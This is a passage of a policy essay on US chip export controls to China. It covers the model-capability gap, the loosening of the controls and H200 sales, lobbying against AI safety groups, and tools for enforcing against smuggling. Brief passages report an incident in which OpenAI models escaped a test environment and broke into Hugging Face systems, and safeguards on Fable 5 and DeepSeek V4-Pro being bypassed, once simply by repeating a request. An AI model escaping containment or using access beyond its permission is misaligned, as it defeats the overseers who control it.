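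Flynn had warned in 2020 that refusing China chips would help it build its own industry. Gregory Allen answered in the CSIS article that Beijing had already decided to build one. It announced more than $100 billion in chip subsidies in 2014, and in 2015 it made replacing imports with Chinese products an explicit goal. The record is consistent with both views. China's ambition predated the controls, but the controls gave Huawei customers who would rather have bought from Nvidia. Even with those customers, Huawei's output has so far remained well below Nvidia's. The full effect, good or bad, may not be visible until the 2030s.

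### How far behind are Chinese models?

Most estimates of the American lead compare closed American models with *open-weight* models, which anyone can download. The comparison is a rough measure of China's position because the best open-weight models of 2026 were Chinese.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses an index that puts old and new models on one scale. It counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored as high as an open-weight model to when the open-weight model's weights became public. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, the gap was 64 days when the weights came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December it was 93 days, or about three months, only because 29 more days had passed.

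Epoch AI's own index also combines many tests into one score. Every leading model on that index since 2023 has been American, and Epoch found that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. For open-weight models, Epoch's *Open-weight models* lists an average gap of three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. The four-month gap was about as large as the improvement from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5.

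Cybersecurity tests show longer gaps. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models 70 hacking tasks, with five attempts at each. It also had them attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that it thought would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026 by the Chinese company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), matched an American model from February 2026 on the hacking tasks and one from November 2025 on the network attack. Barry used a version of Epoch's index built from cybersecurity tests in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* and found a slightly longer gap for GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3.

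| When | What was compared | Gap | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | DeepSeek R1 at release, general tests | 130 days | Raschka |
| September 2025 | Best Chinese models, Toner's judgement | about 9 months | Wiblin |
| October 2025 | Best open-weight models, general tests | about 3 months | Epoch AI |
| May 2026 | Best open-weight models, general tests | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2, cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
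| October 2026 | GLM-5.3, cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months | Barry |
| December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, general tests | 93 days | Raschka |

The last two rows cover different models as well as different skills. Barry's estimate was published before the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro were released, so it describes an older and probably weaker model. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) tested K3.1 Pro on three new simulated networks and found that it performed about as well as an Anthropic model from June. That puts the cybersecurity gap at about five months, counting to the release of Kimi's weights, and AISI judged that the gap had stayed broadly the same since July.

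The measured gap also depends on the choice of tests. Across 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months where the questions were public and eight to ten months where they were private. Developers can prepare for questions they have seen, even without meaning to cheat, so the private tests are probably the better guide.

American caution can also make the gap look smaller. Raschka counts only models the public can use, and he notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. AISI was testing Anthropic's Mythos Preview in April 2026, but the public version, Fable 5, didn't come out until June. If Mythos Preview was about as capable as Fable 5, counting from April would add two months to the lead at that level.

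None of these series is steady enough to show the effect of a single rule. The widest gap on record, according to yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?*, was almost ten months, for DeepSeek's V3. But the comparison of public and private benchmarks found the smallest gap around the time of R1, which DeepSeek released within a month of V3. A fair estimate of the gap for December 2026 is three to seven months, and perhaps longer on tests that developers have not seen.

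### What would the gap have been without the controls?

A gap of three to seven months might mean that the controls failed, or that they worked and that China, with free access to chips, would have caught up or taken the lead.

The quality of a country's AI models must depend on much besides its total compute. World AI compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), and the United States has received about 7.2 times as much of it as China. At that growth rate, a country's compute takes about 20 months to grow 7.2-fold. If total compute alone determined model quality, China would be about 20 months behind, several times the measured gap.

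The gap in compute was even wider for individual training runs. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 4.2 × 10^24 operations to train Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, while Elon Musk's xAI used about 120 times as many for Grok 4. On Epoch's index, Grok 4 scored 147 and the Kimi model 145, a difference within the margin of error. GPT-5, with about 16 times Kimi's compute, scored 150. Epoch calls its compute estimates for both American models speculative, but even if they are several times too high, those models would still have used much more compute than Kimi for similar scores.

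Chinese developers compensated for having less compute in ways that studies of chip supply do not measure. They used efficient designs, learned from published research, rented chips abroad and used *distillation*, training a model on the answers of a more capable one. Most of these methods suit a follower. Distillation can bring a company close to the leader, but it requires a better model to copy, so compute may matter more for overtaking than for staying a few months behind. The controls might therefore have kept China from taking the lead even if they barely changed how far behind it was.

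Studies of compute can show that Chinese developers have fewer chips and estimate what their workarounds cost. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* reports that China's leading AI companies have repeatedly named limited compute as a core constraint. But researchers cannot observe how the same companies would have done with all the chips they wanted. Comparing the companies before and after the controls would not isolate the controls' effect either, because the controls changed several times, Chinese companies had stockpiled chips, and their methods kept improving.

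The best chance of a natural experiment came in November 2026, when a new US rule restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in overseas data centres. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses those chips entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If each new Moonshot model arrives two months behind the frontier, as K3.1 Pro did, and the next follows six months later, the gap grows from two months to eight between releases and averages five. With a release every year, it grows to 14 months and averages eight. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (Ahmed, 2026) gives a similar figure of up to nine months.

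Moonshot's expectation is a forecast, and other Chinese companies might fill the intervals. OpenAI and Anthropic were also making distillation harder at the same time, and one source told The Business Times that this was partly why Z.ai had missed the planned November release of its next flagship. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* likewise describes pressure from both the government and American rivals. If Chinese models fall further behind in 2027, it will therefore be impossible to attribute the whole change to chips.

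The evidence is consistent with the controls having added anywhere from almost nothing to about a year to the American lead, and a few months is a reasonable guess. Their effect on the scale of Chinese AI companies is more certain. Epoch estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth of the AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic combined. A chip shortage is not the only reason, but it limits how many customers a company can serve.

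### What American developers did with the lead

Aschenbrenner argued for a long lead because the leader could use part of it for safety. American companies held back some models in 2025 and 2026. OpenAI postponed its open-weight model in July 2025 for more safety tests and released it on 5 August, a delay of a few weeks.

Anthropic's Mythos model could find and exploit unknown security holes by itself. In April 2026 Anthropic gave it only to selected partners so that defenders could start fixing the holes. The public version, Fable 5, had heavy safeguards, but Rhodium Group reports that it went offline for all users days after its launch. Someone had found a way around the safeguards, and this forced a shutdown under export controls, which had mostly served to hold China back.

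Holding Mythos back gave defenders time, and the lead over China made that time more useful. The first downloadable model to match Anthropic's June version on AISI's tests was Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out in November. Defenders therefore had about seven months from the first restricted release before anyone could download a model of that class and remove its safeguards. Toner calls such an interval an "adaptation buffer" and would rather use it to build defences than try to stop models from spreading. If the chip controls accounted for even two of those seven months, they made a real contribution to safety.

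Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that by late June open-weight models had come so close to Mythos that restricting it no longer mattered much. AISI's later tests suggest he was some months early, but a lead that short helps only organisations that can repair their systems quickly.

Mythos is weaker evidence for Aschenbrenner's argument than it looks. Anthropic was guarding against misuse of the model, not pausing to make sure it could control the next one. Going by Raschka's dates, it released Fable 5 in June and Fable 5.1 in September, and Fable 5.2 led his index by the start of December. OpenAI, not China, was the competitor that limited how long Anthropic could wait, since OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made a similar jump in cybersecurity in the same month as Mythos. In the 2013 race model, only the gap between the top two teams affects safety, and here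 both were American.

Competition also gave companies a reason to weaken their safety commitments. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets the safeguards its models need. The new version allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable protections, provided it first confirmed that the risks had changed and publicly disclosed the adjustment. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to stop training more capable models if it could not guarantee adequate safeguards beforehand. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". Neither company singled out China. Their closest rivals were each other, so a longer American lead over China would not have removed the reason they gave.

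The American lead also depends on keeping the models secure. Toner told Wiblin that the United States was not on track to stop China from stealing its most advanced models, and a single theft could erase months of advantage. Leading American companies have also had trouble controlling their own systems. Rhodium Group describes a 2026 incident in which OpenAI models escaped a closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

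### How careful are Chinese developers?

Slowing Chinese companies does more for safety if they are less careful than American ones. The leading Chinese models have done badly on safeguards against misuse. Z.ai, then called Zhipu, signed international safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Two years later, its GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or hazardous biology tasks in a test by the nonprofit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. AISI found that DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, but that repeating the request a few times got past the refusal.

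Some of this difference comes from publishing weights and has little to do with nationality. American companies that publish their weights also lose the power to ban users or withdraw a model. But the controls may have pushed Chinese companies towards publishing. According to Rhodium Group, China focused on spreading cheap open-weight models because it recognized its constraints, which came largely from the export controls. If so, the controls delayed dangerous capabilities in China but made it more likely that anyone could download models with those capabilities for free once they arrived.

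There is less evidence on how Chinese companies handle keeping control of an AI that resists correction, which is a different problem from refusing a hacker's request. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, graded companies on their safety practices as a whole. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C−, while the Chinese companies Zhipu and DeepSeek failed. The institute cautioned that its grades rewarded voluntary disclosure and self-regulation, which are less customary in China, where companies also answer to government rules on AI. It gave a D each to xAI and Meta, American companies that export controls do not slow.

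## 2025 and 2026: The chip controls are loosened and their backers attacked

Donald Trump's second administration inherited Biden's chip controls and soon began using them as a bargaining tool. It blocked sales of one Nvidia chip to China in April 2025, allowed them again that summer, and in December 2025 agreed to let China buy a much more powerful chip. During the same period, Congress tried to take the decision away from the president. The table shows the status of each measure on 9 December 2026.

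| Measure | Effect | Latest status |
|---|---|---|
| H20 ban, April 2025 | Stopped sales of a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with Biden's rules | Trump reversed it in summer 2025 for 15 per cent of revenue |
| GAIN AI Act, 2025 | Would have put American buyers ahead of Chinese ones | Congress dropped it in December 2025 |
| H200 licences, January 2026 | Allowed sales to approved Chinese buyers | Nvidia had stopped shipping by 17 November 2026 |
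| Overseas data-centre rule, November 2026 | Requires a licence for chips that serve Chinese companies abroad | In force since 19 November; comments open until 19 January 2027 |
| AI Overwatch, Chip Security and MATCH Acts | Would ban the best chips, track chips and tighten controls on chipmaking machines | In the final defence bill, awaiting a House vote |

### Licences for a share of the money

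Transformer's *What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports* attributes the H20 reversal to lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. The deal let Nvidia and AMD sell in China if the US government got a 15 per cent cut, according to The Business Standard's *Nvidia chief courts Republicans amid debate over accelerating AI competition*. In a letter quoted by The National (2025), a group of senators called the lack of leading chips "the defining barrier" to China's catching up in AI and objected that the administration was trading away access to them without asking Congress.

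The deal was also legally doubtful. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* points out that the Constitution forbids federal taxes on exports and that a statute bars BIS from charging for export licences. Former officials worried about the deal because Washington had always refused to negotiate security controls in return for trade concessions. The 15 per cent cut also had no bearing on whether the H20 was dangerous in Chinese hands, which was the main security reason for banning it.

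The H200 was a bigger concession. It does arithmetic as fast as the H100 and has more memory. Trump announced the change after a summit with Xi Jinping, and a formal rule followed in January 2026. According to Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026), Nvidia could send China up to half as many chips as it sold to American customers, sellers had to check buyers to prevent military use, and the government took 25 per cent. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) explains that the chips, which TSMC makes in Taiwan, had to pass through the United States so that the government could collect its share as a tariff. This was presumably for legal reasons, since the Constitution allows taxes on imports.

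Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, called the decision "nuts". Matt Pottinger, a senior Asia adviser in Trump's first term, told a congressional hearing that the sales would "supercharge Beijing's military modernization", according to BusinessWorld's *Trump's greenlight for Nvidia AI chips to China draws fire from lawmakers*.

The chips arrived slowly. *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China* (Stan, 2026) reported the first shipments in late August, when Nvidia was still forecasting no data-centre revenue from China. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) puts sales at $2.4 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November Colette Kress, then interim chief executive, said that shipments had stopped but didn't say why. At $20,000 to $30,000 a chip, sales of $2.4 billion would amount to 80,000 to 120,000 chips, which roughly fits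 reports that Washington had approved ten buyers and that several had received about 10,000 each.

By then the main obstacle was the Chinese government, which was limiting H200 imports to reduce China's dependence on American technology. According to AsiaOne, about 600,000 of the chips were in Hong Kong because the government would not let them into the mainland. American export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so these chips had presumably cleared the American controls. Together they had about seven times the computing power of the Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia. At 30 per cent of full speed, they could perform 10^26 operations, the reporting threshold in Biden's executive order, in under a week.

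### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies could also rent American chips in other countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains how the November 2026 rule addresses this. A seller now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Computing power is significant if it exceeds 12 million in the unit used by the earlier chip rules, which is only about 760 H100s. The cluster on which DeepSeek trained V3 had 2.7 times the limit.

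Linked data centres count as one, so an operator can't stay under the limit by splitting a customer's work between sites. Operators that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, though many American-owned buyers are exempt. And it formally removes most of the abandoned Diffusion Rule, including the controls on model weights, the part that would have done most to protect dangerous models from theft.

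BIS (2026) announced the rule with an odd disclaimer that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written it. The Treasury had been among the departments that doubted strict chip controls in 2022, but four years later it was helping to write a chip rule that BIS, the responsible bureau, seemed reluctant to claim as its own. This weakens the case for crediting or blaming a few CSET recruits for American chip policy, which was still shifting in both directions long after they had left the government.

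### Congress and the defence bill

Congress passes a defence policy bill every year, so attaching a measure to it can help the measure pass. In 2025 Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, attached the GAIN AI Act to the Senate's version. The act would have required chipmakers to offer advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China and other "countries of concern". The White House urged Congress to reject it, according to investingLive's *White House wants Congress to oppose export-restrictions targeting Nvidia chips to China* (2025). Nvidia also lobbied against it, and Congress left the act out of the final bill.

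Supporters of the chip controls responded with tougher bills. In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI Overwatch Act, which would let Congress review chip exports much as it reviews arms sales. Bloomberg Government's *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After Nvidia's China Win* (2026) reports that the act would also ban sales of Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, for at least two years. By July, senators planned to add the act to the defence bill, along with the Chip Security Act, which concerns smuggling, and the MATCH Act, which presses allies to restrict chipmaking machines. The Chinese embassy, quoted in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026), told Washington to stop "weaponising" trade and technology.

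The House passed its first version of the defence bill by 216 votes to 212. Lee (2026), in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, explains that most Democrats opposed it because of the war in Iran. The narrow margin therefore doesn't measure opinion on chips. In September Nvidia and AMD were lobbying the administration to remove or soften the chip measures, according to Mills (2026) in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) reports that Senate Democrats pressed Trump on the subject while he met Xi.

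Huang resigned in November over an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer that US prosecutors are investigating over chip smuggling. American officials allege that the former executive has links to Chinese intelligence, which China denies. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Nvidia rehired Huang, and on 3 December senators questioned him in public. He denied sharing sensitive information. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reports that all three chip bills were in the House's final text and that Congress was on track to pass them within days.

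Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, get the bill's details from Chris McGuire, who helped design the 2022 controls at the National Security Council. He said the bill would ban Blackwell sales to China for 18 months and make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to AI chips. He also said the MATCH Act had become weaker but would still cut off several important machines that China can buy today. The Blackwell ban would be shorter than the 30-month ban in the SAFE Act, a Senate proposal of late 2025 described by Parameter. As McGuire summarised it, the ban would not cover the H200, although Congress would gain power over exports of advanced chips.

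### Keeping China out or keeping it hooked

Biden's officials wanted to keep China from reaching powerful AI first. The historian Chris Miller, quoted by Brookings, wrote that the "real cause" of the 2022 controls was the National Security Council's belief that advanced chips would drive progress in AI. On that view, every advanced chip sold to China shortens the American lead.

David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, thought keeping Chinese companies dependent on American chips mattered more than limiting sales. Huang, whose company sells the chips, agreed. He argued that weaker chips would only drive Chinese customers away, and in April 2026 he called giving up the Chinese market "a disservice to our country". On this view, America wins if the world's AI, including China's, runs on American technology. The sales would pay for American research and deny Huawei the customers it needs to improve.

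Khan and Flynn made much the same argument in 2020, though supporters of the controls sometimes treat it as an excuse for making money. But they combined it with a call for strict controls on chipmaking machines. Selling H200s while tightening the machine controls through the MATCH Act would in some ways be closer to CSET's original advice than Biden's policy was.

The H200 episode weakened the argument that selling American chips to China would make it dependent on them, because Chinese companies wanted the chips but their government kept most of them out. Beijing had also banned foreign AI chips from new state data-centre projects, and Huang said that Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market had fallen from 95 per cent to zero, according to Webull's *Nvidia CEO Huang Blasts Proposed State AI Laws Moments After Trump Meeting*.

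Sacks could answer that Beijing learned from the earlier bans not to rely on American suppliers. *U.S. Tightens Grip on AI Chips* similarly warned in 2025 that further limits would strengthen China's own chipmakers. That may be true, in which case the time to keep China dependent was before October 2022. By 2026 the choice was mostly between selling China as many chips as it would accept and selling it fewer.

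### Does it matter whether superintelligence is near?

Brookings published its defence of the H200 sales on 26 February 2026. It built on an argument Sullivan and his co-author Tal Feldman had made in Foreign Affairs the month before, that the right chip policy depends on whether AI is accelerating towards superintelligence or levelling off. If it is accelerating, the leader may gain an advantage that others can't quickly copy, and Sullivan and Feldman would tighten controls "to the limits of enforceability". If it is levelling off, strict controls shut American companies out of their largest foreign market and achieve very little. Brookings thought AI was levelling off, arguing that scaling "seems to have hit a wall" and that future progress would come from useful applications.

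That claim soon looked wrong. Within about two months, Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had both become much better at hacking, and progress stayed fast for the rest of the year. Rapid progress doesn't prove that superintelligence is near, but it does remove the premise of Brookings's case for looser controls. Brookings's other main point has held up better, since Chinese companies kept producing strong models with fewer and worse chips.

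Brookings also required its opponents to prove more than they needed to. Strict controls can be worthwhile even if superintelligence is probably not close. Suppose the chance that it is close is *p*, and that the controls bring a benefit *B* if it is and a harm *H* if it is not. The controls are worth having when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*H*. If *B* is ten times *H*, *p* needs to be above about 9 per cent, and if the two are equal, it needs to be above 50 per cent.

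In Sullivan's view, *B* is clearly positive because America would reach superintelligence first. Someone whose main fear is loss of control can't assume that *B* is positive. If American developers use the lead to go faster, *B* could be close to zero or even negative, and then the nearness of superintelligence is no argument for the controls. The Brookings article doesn't mention this possibility, and neither does Sullivan in the passages it quotes.

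By November 2026, even the administration that had loosened the controls was using the term "superintelligence". BIS's announcement of the data-centre rule refers to "advanced super intelligence (SI) chips", and Banks now calls his bill the "SI Overwatch" Act. This is stronger evidence that the term has become politically fashionable than that anyone has changed their forecast.

### The "doomer" campaign

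Nvidia had already dismissed Biden's Diffusion Rule as "doomer science fiction". In September 2025, with the Senate about to take up the defence bill, it told Republicans that the GAIN AI Act was the work of "AI doomers", people who fear that AI could destroy humanity, and linked them to effective altruism and the left. This baffled some of the act's backers. Banks, a prominent China hawk, was promoting it as "America First".

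Sacks widened the attack in November with a post on X that blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" financed by effective altruist billionaires. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) traces the claim to Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has mapped hundreds of groups worried about existential risk. Weiss-Blatt estimated that a few donors had given these groups more than $1 billion and named Open Philanthropy as "by far" the largest donor. The foundation replied that it supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on the risks of AI and also wanted AI's benefits.

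Grant records confirm the funding, but Sacks's evidence that it changed public opinion is weak. He cited polls in which 83 per cent of Chinese respondents but only 39 per cent of Americans thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The two countries could differ for many reasons besides charitable grants. Matthew Adelstein, a blogger sympathetic to effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, which are not the fears the donors paid to spread.

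Two years earlier, Jacobin had accused much the same network of stirring up a cold war with China. Now Nvidia and Sacks, a White House adviser, were accusing it of alarmism that stood in the way of American business. Both charges can be true, because a person who thinks advanced AI is extremely dangerous has a reason to keep it from a rival government. Jacobin had itself named fear of AI in authoritarian hands as the motive. But critics can't consistently call the same policy both needlessly hostile to China and soft on it, unless they mean that the controls backfire and help Huawei. Nvidia and Sacks were close to arguing that, but it is a claim about the policy's results, not about anyone's sympathies.

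Both sets of critics also treated the network as if it had one policy, although the same foundation funded work on cooperation with China. Neither charge fits the texts very well. The safety groups avoided the subject of loss of control when they argued for the GAIN AI Act, as CSET had in its chip papers.

### What safety groups gained from the hawks

The clearest record of the alliance is a joint letter of 9 September 2025 to the Senate's leaders. Brad Carson signed it for Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), an advocacy group that supports AI regulation, and Oren Cass signed for American Compass, a conservative economic think tank. The letter calls chips the "jet fuel" of AI and the GAIN AI Act an "America First pro-innovation" measure. It points out that Huang had told investors that his chips were sold out while Nvidia was telling Washington that there was no shortage. If chips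 were plentiful, Nvidia could supply its American customers first and still sell to China. This is a rather good argument against Nvidia, but the letter never mentions accidents or loss of control.

The bill might not have served those concerns anyway. Some effective altruists had defended export controls as a way to slow China without speeding up the United States. The GAIN AI Act was meant to speed up the United States too, by moving scarce chips from Chinese buyers to American ones. Gregory Allen of CSIS told Transformer that every chip Nvidia would have sold to China since 2022 would have left fewer for customers elsewhere. If he is right, ordinary export bans have also been sending extra chips to American developers, who are closest to building a system nobody can control.

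The safety groups gained powerful allies. Republicans including Banks and Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, now back measures that Democrats such as Elizabeth Warren also want. Safety advocates spoke up for the chip controls, which AI companies were reluctant to do. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation told Transformer that companies feared Nvidia would "move you to the back of the line" if they spoke up. Former officials such as McGuire gave the campaign technical expertise.

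It is much less clear that the safety groups changed the outcome. The GAIN AI Act failed in 2025 despite their support, and the 2026 measures gained momentum after the scandal at Nvidia, which the groups did not cause. Many hawks also needed no encouragement from them. Pottinger based his case on Chinese military power, and *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress* (Scissors and Wong, 2026), written for the conservative American Enterprise Institute, attacked Washington for "protecting loopholes for China to exploit". The public also leaned towards controls. In a December survey cited in IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026), 57 per cent of Americans favoured strict limits on selling China the best AI chips and 36 per cent opposed them.

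The alliance would do more for AI safety if hawks who learned about AI through chips went on to support safety rules for American companies, but there is little sign of this so far. In December 2025 Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, admitted that he lacked the votes to override state AI laws, which Trump and Huang had both wanted. This relieved people who want AI regulated, but nothing connects it to the chip campaign. Banks argues for his bill on the grounds that America should not arm its enemies, and a senator can believe that without wanting to limit what American companies build.

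The harm is also hard to attribute to the alliance. Republicans were attacking the safety donors' influence in Washington before the GAIN AI Act existed, and Sacks already opposed regulating AI companies. But the chip fight gave Nvidia, one of the richest companies in the world, its own reason to discredit safety groups, because a ban on sales to China would cost it far more than safety tests on AI models would. Opponents of domestic safety bills could then use Nvidia's "doomer" label too.

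The safety groups' own writing harmed AI safety more directly. In a letter to senators, Americans for Responsible Innovation warned that if America fell behind on compute it risked "falling behind on innovation", and promised that the bill would protect the American lead. OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz had used the same fear to argue against safety rules. A senator persuaded by the letter would believe that chips should stay in America and that America must stay ahead, but would find no reason in it to ask an American developer to slow down.

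## 2024 to 2026: Enforcement tools as groundwork for safety oversight

The Chip Security Act, one of three chip bills Congress has been considering for its annual defence bill, would make companies show where their exported AI chips are. Most of its backers want to stop smuggling to China. Some people in AI safety also hope that governments could one day use the same location tools to check whether countries are keeping an agreement to limit dangerous AI. If they are right, the export controls may have helped safety despite doing little, if anything, to slow China.

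### The enforcement gap

Jensen Huang told senators on 3 December 2026 that he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, according to Mollman's *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026). Nobody knows how many computers. American law reserves criminal penalties for wilful violations, so a chip company that checks its buyers more closely than the law requires may only learn things that put it at legal risk.

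The best-known estimate of AI chip smuggling into China comes from Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a CNAS working paper that Open Philanthropy funded. They estimate that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. At the median, smuggled chips would account for about 10 per cent of the computing power for training that China acquired that year, with a range of 1 to 40 per cent.

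Their method explains why the range is so wide. They assumed that between 38 and 150 sellers in China each moved between 17 and 1,000 banned chips a month, and ran many simulations with values drawn from those ranges. Values roughly in the middle, 75 sellers each moving 130 chips a month, give 117,000 chips a year. The two lowest values give about 8,000 and the two highest give 1.8 million. They also allowed a 20 per cent chance that a few cloud companies in other Asian countries were acting as fronts and passing on additional chips in bulk.

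Grunewald and Fist write in one place that the evidence "strongly suggests" that at least 100,000 chips were smuggled, but under their own model this is only more likely than not.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a higher estimate for a longer period. Epoch estimated that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought computing power equal to 660,000 H100s into China, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of China's AI compute. The estimate uses CNAS figures for the number of sellers and their sales, so it is not independent of the CNAS estimate.

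Epoch also added up the publicly alleged cases, which come to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases account for about 90 per cent of that:

- US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips through another company. The indictment explicitly claims only that $510 million worth of servers reached China, but Epoch reads other passages in it as suggesting that at least half of all the chips did.
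- Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company whose former executive had the affair with Huang, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at its sites. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and missing chips are not proof of smuggling.

The total depends mostly on how much smuggling stays hidden. If 200,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents reached China, and investigators and reporters detect 80 per cent of smuggling, the true total is 250,000. If they detect 10 per cent, it is 2 million. Epoch considered detection rates across that range.

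Even a single smuggled order can matter. One smuggler reportedly arranged the sale of 2,400 H100s to a Chinese customer, more chips than DeepSeek used to train V3.

BIS had few people to stop chip smuggling. In mid-2025, according to Grunewald and Fist, it had six export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia. The year before, it reportedly had two in-house Mandarin speakers. Its enforcement budget was about $55 million, less than half of what smugglers probably earned from three cases reported in the press. The White House had asked Congress to raise the bureau's total budget from $191 million to $313 million. Grunewald and Fist calculated that fines on 2,100 smuggled H100s a year would cover the increase.

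### Registers, inspections and customer checks

Officials enforcing export controls want to know whether a chip is in China, while inspectors checking an AI agreement would want to know whether a data centre is training a model above an agreed limit. The table compares what each tool can contribute to these two tasks.

| Tool | Is this chip in China? | Is this data centre training above the limit? |
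|---|---|---|
| Ownership register | Shows who should have the chip | Shows who has enough chips to do it |
| Inspection | Shows where the chip was on one day | Can show it, if inspectors may examine the computing records |
| Customer checks by cloud companies | Show whether a Chinese company is renting the chip | Show the most computing a customer could have done there |
| Location verification | Can prove that it is not | Shows nothing |
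| Limits built into hardware | Could stop the chip from working there | Could prevent some large training runs |

Grunewald and Fist drafted a rule for a register that BIS could set up without new powers. Anyone who transferred more than 100 controlled chips within three months would have to report the serial numbers, the new owner and the new location. The rule would cover only transfers involving a foreign place or company, and it would not count leases as changes of ownership. CSIS's *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* proposes similar record-keeping for shipping, with certified distributors, tagged shipments and electronic waybills.

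The serial numbers and reporting forms would carry over to an AI agreement, but the register's coverage would be too narrow. If an American developer bought 100,000 chips from an American seller for a site in Texas, none of them would appear in the register. The register would also omit the tenant of a rented data centre.

An agreement also needs a more complete count of chips than export enforcement does. Catching half of all smuggled chips would be a great success for BIS. But the 660,000 H100-equivalents in Epoch's median estimate were about 3 per cent of the world's AI compute, comparable to xAI's entire supply at the time. A register that covered 97 per cent of the world's compute could therefore still miss enough to supply a leading AI company.

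The usefulness of an inspection depends on what inspectors are allowed to examine. Nvidia sends staff to customers' sites to confirm that chips are still where they should be, which only requires counting them. Grunewald and Fist warn that smugglers can easily fool such visits, and that buyers can combine small orders into a large cluster afterwards. An inspector couldn't determine from even an accurate count whether the chips had been used for a banned training run.

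One way to check their work would be to have the developer save the model at regular intervals during training and record the data used in between. Inspectors would then rerun a random sample of these steps and see whether they got the recorded results. If 10 per cent of the steps were false and the inspectors reran 30, the chance of missing every false one would be about 4 per cent (0.9^30). The inspectors would need access to the model and its training data, which companies guard closely. They would also need another way to find undeclared chips, and a register and location checks would help with that.

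Cloud companies already know how many chips a customer rents and for how long, because they bill for them. Suppose a customer rents 10,000 H100s for 30 days. Even at full speed, those chips could perform only about 2.6 × 10^25 operations, a quarter of the 10^26 threshold in Biden's executive order. The cloud company could therefore certify that the customer had not crossed the threshold on its machines, without looking at the customer's data. A customer who rented 40,000 H100s for 100 days could have crossed it, so that case would need a closer look.

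The November 2026 rule on overseas data centres gives cloud companies a reason to keep such records, since they need to know where a large customer is headquartered and how much computing it gets. But the rule covers only customers from China and certain other countries. Nobody has to add up what one customer rents from several companies, and a developer that owns its data centres has no cloud company to check it.

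The checks also burden honest buyers. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, quotes a manager at an American reseller with a Malaysian office, who supported the aim but worried about "vilifying an entire region".

### How location verification works

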